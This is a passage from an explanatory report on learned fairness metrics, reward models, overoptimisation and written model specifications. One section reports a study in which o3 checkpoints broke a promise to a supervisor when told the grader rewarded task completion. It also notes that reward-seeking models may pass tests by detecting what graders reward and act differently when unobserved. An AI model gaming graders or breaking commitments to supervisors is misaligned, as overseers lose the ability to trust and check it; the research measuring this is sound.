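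The table also gives each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its prediction and the outcome (1 for a rearrest, 0 for none). Lower is better, and a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has a Brier score of 0.25.

| Model | Pairs over the tolerance | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at a tolerance of 0.1 | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
| Trained at 0.039 and 0.063 | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
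| Trained at 0.039 for everyone | 1.9% | 66.6% | 0.222 |
| Model trained at 0.1, scores moved a quarter of the way to 0.5 | 9.5% | 68.1% | 0.216 |
| The same, moved halfway | 2.0% | 68.1% | 0.224 |
| The same, moved three-quarters of the way | 0.4% | 68.1% | 0.236 |
| The same, moved nine-tenths of the way | 0.0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

The accuracy lost by training to the judges' tolerances is small, given that accuracy varied by about 0.6 points between the five data splits. A penalty that applied one fixed tolerance to all pairs within distance 1 reduced violations less, from 31.2 to 16.1 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. The two procedures also sampled pairs differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

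The lower rows involve no retraining. Moving every score halfway to 0.5 produced fewer violations and better accuracy than training to the judges' tolerances did. The harm shows up only in the Brier score, where the original model improves on a constant 0.5 by 0.039, but by only 0.006 after the largest shift.

A similarity rule limits how much people's scores can differ but doesn't require them to differ at all, so a developer can satisfy it by making the scores less informative about everyone. In the extreme case, which Yeom and Fredrikson point out for their smoothing method, noise spread evenly over all possible inputs gives everyone the same score, and the model satisfies every metric but is useless.

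The people subject to the scores may gain nothing either. If two similar defendants have scores of 0.35 and 0.65, the largest shift moves them to 0.485 and 0.515, which is within both tolerances. A court with a cut-off of 0.5 still releases the first and detains the second. The shift also leaves the order of all the defendants unchanged, and anyone who knows the factor can recover the original scores by multiplying each new score's distance from 0.5 by ten.

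Shah's remedy is to report a measure such as the Brier score alongside the violations. Changing the rule itself is harder. Ilvento considers also requiring that dissimilar people be treated differently, but a yes-or-no classifier must give the same answer to at least two of any three people, even if all three are equally far apart.

### A matrix moved to other features

In these experiments, two COMPAS scores replaced sex and the severity of the charge, so the violation rates don't measure compliance with the judges' standard.

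Each entry in a matrix is the weight given to a difference in a particular feature or combination of features. Suppose the judges thought sex hardly mattered, so its weight was 0.1. If that weight is applied to a COMPAS score instead, two defendants who are otherwise identical but 2.5 standard deviations apart on the score have a squared distance of 0.1 × 2.5² = 0.625. They count as similar, although no judge said that such a difference was unimportant. The entries for combinations are also wrong, because a weight for sex combined with age now applies to a COMPAS score combined with age. Shah therefore treats the matrices as fixed numerical constraints in this comparison. The results still show how such constraints affect predictions.

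Less visible changes can have the same effect. Like many researchers, Shah measured each feature in standard deviations. If prior offences vary half as much in another county, the same difference in offences is twice as many standard deviations there, so the same matrix permits larger gaps in scores. A good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in another, as with the toxicity classifiers that passed on one source of sentence pairs and failed on another.

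### Asking fresh judges

The direct way to find distances that the metric overstates is to ask people again. A certified model gives nearly equal scores to pairs the metric rates as similar, so only the pairs it scores differently can reveal these errors. If new judges say that some of those pairs deserve the same treatment, the metric has overstated the distance and allowed the model to treat them differently.

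A test could draw 300 random pairs of current applicants whose scores differ by more than the tolerance, and show the records to people who took no part in fitting the metric. They shouldn't see the scores or the metric's verdict, which could influence their answers. If they object to none, the error rate among all such pairs is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If they object to 30, it is probably between 7 and 13 per cent. Extra pairs from just outside the similarity limit would test the metric where it is most likely to be wrong, as long as the researcher counts them separately.

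Judges also disagree with each other, so the researcher needs several judges for each pair. If two judges agree on only about 77 per cent of similarity questions, as Shah's results suggest, nobody can expect a metric to match each judge much more often than that.

No published study seems to have fitted a metric to people's judgments, certified a model against it and then run such a test. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* comes closest. The researchers trained a model to predict rearrest for a violent offence from Maryland court records. They then picked 14 pairs of defendants whom a similarity function rated highly similar but the model put in different risk classes. In one pair, both defendants faced a violent non-felony charge and had 15 previous arrests. The model classed the one with a single conviction as "low-risk" and the one with two as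 "high-risk".

Each of 234 people judged all 14 pairs. Some saw only criminal history, and others also saw race, age or sex.

| What judges saw | Share of ratings that called the different treatment fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| With race | 55.9% |
| With age | 58.5% |
| With sex | 54.2% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. More strikingly, people accepted the different treatment more than half the time, when they should have called nearly all of it unfair if the function had captured their sense of similarity. Some may have assumed that there were good reasons for the model's decisions. The researchers also paid bonuses to encourage answers in line with common sense, which could have led people to guess the popular answer.

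Taken at face value, the ratings mean the function was stricter than the judges, which is the safe kind of error. The study couldn't detect the unsafe kind because it showed the judges no pairs that the function rated as dissimilar. The researchers also chose the function themselves instead of learning it from judgments, and they didn't certify the model.

Dorner and colleagues point out that neither Ilvento nor Mukherjee and colleagues validated their learned metrics with human feedback. They tested their own similarity classifier against new judgments of 500 sentence pairs, and it missed more than half of the exceptions. Wang and colleagues tested their distances on defendants left out of the fitting, but used risk ratings from the same former jurors. Shah's tolerance study could have tested whether people agreed that pairs within the fitted limit were similar, but its instructions told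 participants in advance that these pairs were similar.

With five judges for each of 300 pairs, the missing test would take 1,500 answers, fewer than the 2,150 that Jung and colleagues collected from their students.

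## From fairness metrics to the behaviour of general AI systems

A similarity metric for loans or bail compares people on a few recorded facts. Developers of language models also learn from comparisons, but their cases can involve any request a user might type and any answer the model might give. Halpern and colleagues justify the approach as the fairness researchers do, by arguing that people recognise acceptable behaviour much better than they can define it.

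### How a reward model is fitted and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). The developer trains it on judges' choices between two answers to the same request, adjusting the network to make the following penalty, added up over all the comparisons, as small as possible:

log(1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))).

Here y⁺ is the answer the judge preferred and y⁻ is the one she rejected. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, because the penalty is smallest when the scores make the judges' choices most probable. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

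The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. The usual objective is

average score − (1/β) × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training, and β sets how hard the developer pushes for a high score. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

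Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of answer 10 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores it 1 point above all the others. Its share rises to 23 per cent with β = 1 and to 94 per cent with β = 5. If judges would have thought this kind of answer no better than the rest, both increases are due entirely to a 1-point error in the reward model.

A reward model can partly serve as a specification. It scores any answer to any request, including those no judge has seen, and anyone with access to the network can run the check. But it has no pass mark, because the comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same request. A score of 3 could mean an excellent answer to one request and a terrible answer to another. If both answers are harmful, the judge still picks one, and the data doesn't record that neither was acceptable. Judges also can't read a network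 with billions of weights and decide whether they endorse it. They can only look at its scores one at a time.

### What carries over and what changes

People who judge chatbot answers can be inconsistent, as Wu's experiment with switched answers suggested, and they disagree with each other. Fitting a single score to their judgements hides the disagreement, because the score ranks answers roughly by their Borda count.

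That ranking depends on which answers the judges compared, just as the toxicity classifiers' results depended on the source of the sentence pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways a reward model has to generalise: from the answers judges saw to new answers, from the chosen requests to new requests, and from the judges' preferences to everyone else's. The first is harder here than in lending because training a language model changes the answers that the reward model has to score, while a new lending model may leave the pool of applicants much the same.

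Text also has no agreed list of features. Shah could describe a defendant with a handful of numbers and fit a matrix to them, but there is no accepted formula for the distance between two essays. So the results on how many judgments are needed to fit a matrix, and the proofs that a model conforms to one, don't transfer directly. Demir and colleagues instead compared a reward model's scores for a chatbot's answers.

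The biggest change is how the developer uses the result. A similarity metric only limits how differently a model may treat two people, and Ilvento can make an uncertain metric safer by lowering every distance. With a reward model, lowering every reward by the same amount leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, and lowering only some rewards favours the other answers. A language model is trained to maximise its reward, so it tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

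### Early results on overoptimisation

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) saw this effect in some of the first language models trained on human comparisons. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A little training against the reward model produced summaries that people preferred. With much more training, people liked the summaries less and less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. This effect is called overoptimisation, and it occurs when the learned score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall.

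Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so one large reward model played the part of the human judge. Smaller reward models learned from its answers, and the researchers then optimised against the smaller models. In one method, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The true score, as given by the large model, followed the curve

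d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/2b, and beyond d = a/b the answers are worse than before any optimisation. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally did better. The large model never changed its mind or disagreed with itself, so the decline can't be blamed on unsteady judges.

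Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show how soon the decline will begin. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top score to one answer in a thousand. This hardly affects its accuracy, but if a program writes a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the thousand is such a mistake. Accuracy also depends on the test. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on its predecessor.

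### Models that follow the grader

Overoptimisation does not require the model to understand anything, since training reinforces whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They use "grader" for any process that scores a model's outputs, such as a reward model or a program that checks whether code passes its tests.

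Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does what its developers want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree:

1. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and reports in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
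3. They gave both copies a task that required promising a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, when the task couldn't be finished without it.

If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Each figure is the share of about 300 trials in which the model broke its promise.

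| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. On neutral questions of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average over the run, while its preferences among other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

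To test the method, the researchers trained three models to favour the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the authority it had been trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post about the same study, also reports on a model that another group had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap shifted far less for a second cheating model.

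The documents may have had side effects. In the early version of o3, both sets reduced promise-breaking below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent. This affects the levels of promise-breaking more than the gaps between the two sets. The results also come from unfinished models, so they don't show how often a released product would behave this way.

The finding still weakens any check that uses the same grader as training. A lender's classifier behaves the same whether or not it is being audited, so a larger sample gives a better estimate of its violations. But a reward-seeking model may pass every test in the sample by detecting what the test rewards. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader wouldn't remove the problem, because the model might behave differently where nobody is grading it.

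### Turning comparisons back into rules

One way to inspect a set of comparisons is to look for the rules behind the judges' choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce those choices. The program first shows a language model each comparison and asks for rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model then works out which answer each remaining rule favours in every comparison. The program scores each rule by its matches with the judges' choices minus its mismatches, and keeps the highest-scoring rules.

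Language models already agree with most people about which answers are good, which makes the method hard to test on ordinary data. Findeis and colleagues therefore took comparisons of chatbot answers that four people had judged and reversed the majority's choices. Without rules, the language model GPT-4o matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With rules learned from 65 comparisons, it matched 66 per cent of the choices in a separate set of 65. When they used 324 comparisons for learning and 324 for testing, GPT-4o matched 34 per cent without rules and 61 per cent with them. The rules captured some of the information in the choices but lost much of it.

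The behaviour that a list of principles specifies also depends on who interprets it, whereas a Mahalanobis matrix gives the same distance whoever does the calculation. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance on the reversed choices when it used rules written by GPT-4o.

The method may be most useful for showing developers what they are about to teach a model. In two large collections of human comparisons, *PRISM* and *Chatbot Arena*, a rule to choose the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57 to 58 per cent of the choices it applied to. A rule to choose numbered lists matched 72 per cent in *PRISM*. Few developers would put either rule in a specification, but a reward model fitted to these data could learn both. Findeis and colleagues caution that a match doesn't prove the judges followed the rule, since longer answers may also contain more information. They also caution that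 several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked people directly for their criteria. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 requests on contested subjects. For each request they ranked four answers, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. Many of these conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request.

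A program can use the criteria to score new answers. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds points equal to its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average adds 10 points, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated 10. People can read these criteria, unlike the weights of a reward model, but someone still had to choose how much each one counts.

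In a second study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores ordered 75 to 76 per cent of pairs the same way as the average ranking of everyone who judged the request. The first figure is lower partly because no single score can match two people who disagree. The short version did as well as the full one, so most of the useful information was in a few criteria. However, the researchers had rewritten one of the three answers to each request to fit the criteria, so the scores might be worse at predicting choices between ordinary answers.

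*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting from a written constitution and using comparisons to measure how well models follow it. The models themselves are the judges. Each judge sees two models' answers to a question, reflects on both in light of the constitution, and picks one or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, and if it reverses its choice, the program records a tie. A version of the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves.

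The researchers ranked eight models this way on kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, using about 30,000 comparisons for each. People who judged answers for kindness disagreed with the model judges about as much as they disagreed with one another. As a further check, 15 models judged one another's answers to difficult science questions without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their test results.

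The models' own accounts were a poor substitute for the ranking. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness but ranked sixth out of eight. A high rank shows only that a model follows the constitution better than the other models do, so one of the eight would rank first even if all of them were unkind. The weighting also assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness, which the researchers think is plausible but wouldn't expect of every trait.

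### Specifications written by hand

Developers also write rules themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec is in ordinary English, and each section has a level of authority, so a safety rule, for instance, overrides a user's instruction. Public comparisons can also inform it. In 2025, OpenAI used a survey of people's preferences to propose changes, and distinguished clarifying vague wording, where people agreed with the principle, from changing the principles themselves.

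OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The revision also removed much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Values cover more situations than detailed rules do, but it is harder to check whether an answer shows care than whether it follows a formatting rule.

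Well-chosen examples can narrow the meaning of a value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so these examples don't show what to do in difficult cases. Comparisons that every judge answers the same way have a similar weakness.

Written rules can also contradict each other, leaving no acceptable answer. This can't happen with Jung and colleagues' constraints, because giving everyone the same score always satisfies them. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Model Spec before its October revision. One rule was that the model should not change parts of a text that the user hadn't asked it to change. Another, at the same level of authority, was that code should normally run. A model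 asked only to add comments to code with a syntax error would have to break one of these rules.

To find such cases, Xie and colleagues split the document into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had a language model look for situations in which two rules applied and no answer could satisfy both. The model had to consider exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. It reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. OpenAI responded positively and began discussing them.

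Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weak points by observing models instead of reading the rules. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. One asked for a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and their answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

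The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec on samples of 1,000 requests. Three language models, including one of the five (o3), judged the answers by majority vote. In the table, an answer fails if the majority rated it a violation or ambiguous.

| Requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
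| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five different answers all fail, the rules may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions and vague wording in such cases. But the method is indirect. As Xie and colleagues point out, models can disagree because of how they were trained, and they won't disagree over a contradiction they all resolve in the same way.

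The three judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, often because they interpreted a principle differently. Shah's human judges, who had no rulebook and answered a simpler question about similarity, reached a kappa of 0.51 to 0.55. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but writing a rule down evidently doesn't guarantee that readers will interpret it the same way. Such disagreement also makes compliance figures less certain. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models and found that even the better ones fell short of their developers' rules. Claude-3-7-sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and gpt-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's rules.

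*Mind the Gap* (2026) relays an argument by Buyl and colleagues that the people and programs that rank answers use a great deal of their own discretion when principles conflict or give too little guidance. A developer who trains a model on a written specification may therefore still be training it on those rankers' unstated standards.

### Whether preferences are the right target

A comparison records which answer is better but not why. A model can therefore predict people's choices accurately without capturing how they make them, as Cousins and colleagues warn about the kidney decisions.

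Better questions can help. For example, if two answers differ only in length, the choice between them shows whether length matters. Researchers can also ask people for their reasons, as Hitzig and colleagues did, but these may be unreliable, since Wu's workers gave explanations for choices they hadn't made.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows people the decisions behind a language model's answers before they choose, and lets them change those decisions. For example, a model asked whether we should fear death might answer that fear isn't useful, which replaces the question with another one without saying so. In one part of a study with 15 participants, people compared four answers to a controversial or risky request and described how an assistant should respond. They then used the system to explore the decisions behind possible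 answers and wrote the description again. Participants said the system helped them see what an answer assumed. The study was small, and these reports don't establish that the second descriptions were better specifications.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences don't fully capture people's values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale, so no single score can represent them. They also reject aligning AI to the combined preferences of many people. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as general assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, a student may prefer a tutor who praises a weak essay and still think a good tutor would point out its faults.

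One reply is that comparisons don't have to be about preferences. Jung and colleagues asked whether a model should treat two defendants equally, and Dorner and colleagues asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. Neither asked what the judges would like for themselves. A developer could similarly ask which answer a good tutor would give and fit the same formula to the judgements. The objection then applies more to the question developers ask than to comparison as a method.

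A second reply is that any agreed standard will be vague in places. People who have negotiated a standard for tutors will still face essays that it doesn't clearly cover, and comparing specific answers is a practical way to find out what they meant. Developers can also point out that training on comparisons has worked well for tasks on which judges largely agree, as Halpern and colleagues note.

Neither reply deals with values that can't be put on one scale. A Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a number, even when judges think that neither of two answers is better and that the two aren't equally good. Letting judges say they can't decide would at least record this, but a developer who then trains on a single score discards that information. Comparisons are therefore easier to defend as evidence about a standard that people have stated and can revise than as the standard itself.

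### What a proof would ask of a specification

Some researchers want proofs that an advanced AI system is safe, like the certificates for fair classifiers but much broader. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme that requires a model of how the system's actions affect the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model.

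A reward model falls well short of this. It scores text, whereas the specification has to cover what happens after someone acts on the text. It also has no pass mark, so a developer would have to choose one. Even a proof that every answer scores above that mark would offer little protection, because the reward model may be wrong about the answers it scores highest.

Written rules describe acceptable behaviour more directly, but somebody would have to translate them into mathematics. Xie and colleagues avoid this translation because formal languages tend to lose exceptions, defaults and the differences between "may", "should" and "must". They use a language model as the verifier instead, but its findings aren't proofs, and it was wrong about eight of the 13 conflicts it reported.

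No specification learned from human comparisons seems to have met the standard that Dalrymple and colleagues set. A fitted similarity metric comes closest in form because it is an explicit formula that existing verifiers can handle. But it covers only one narrow requirement, and nobody appears to have certified a model against a metric learned from people's judgments about fairness. For now, the requirements that are easiest to prove are those that engineers can already write down exactly, such as a ban on a program changing files outside one folder, and these don't need to be learned from human judgments.
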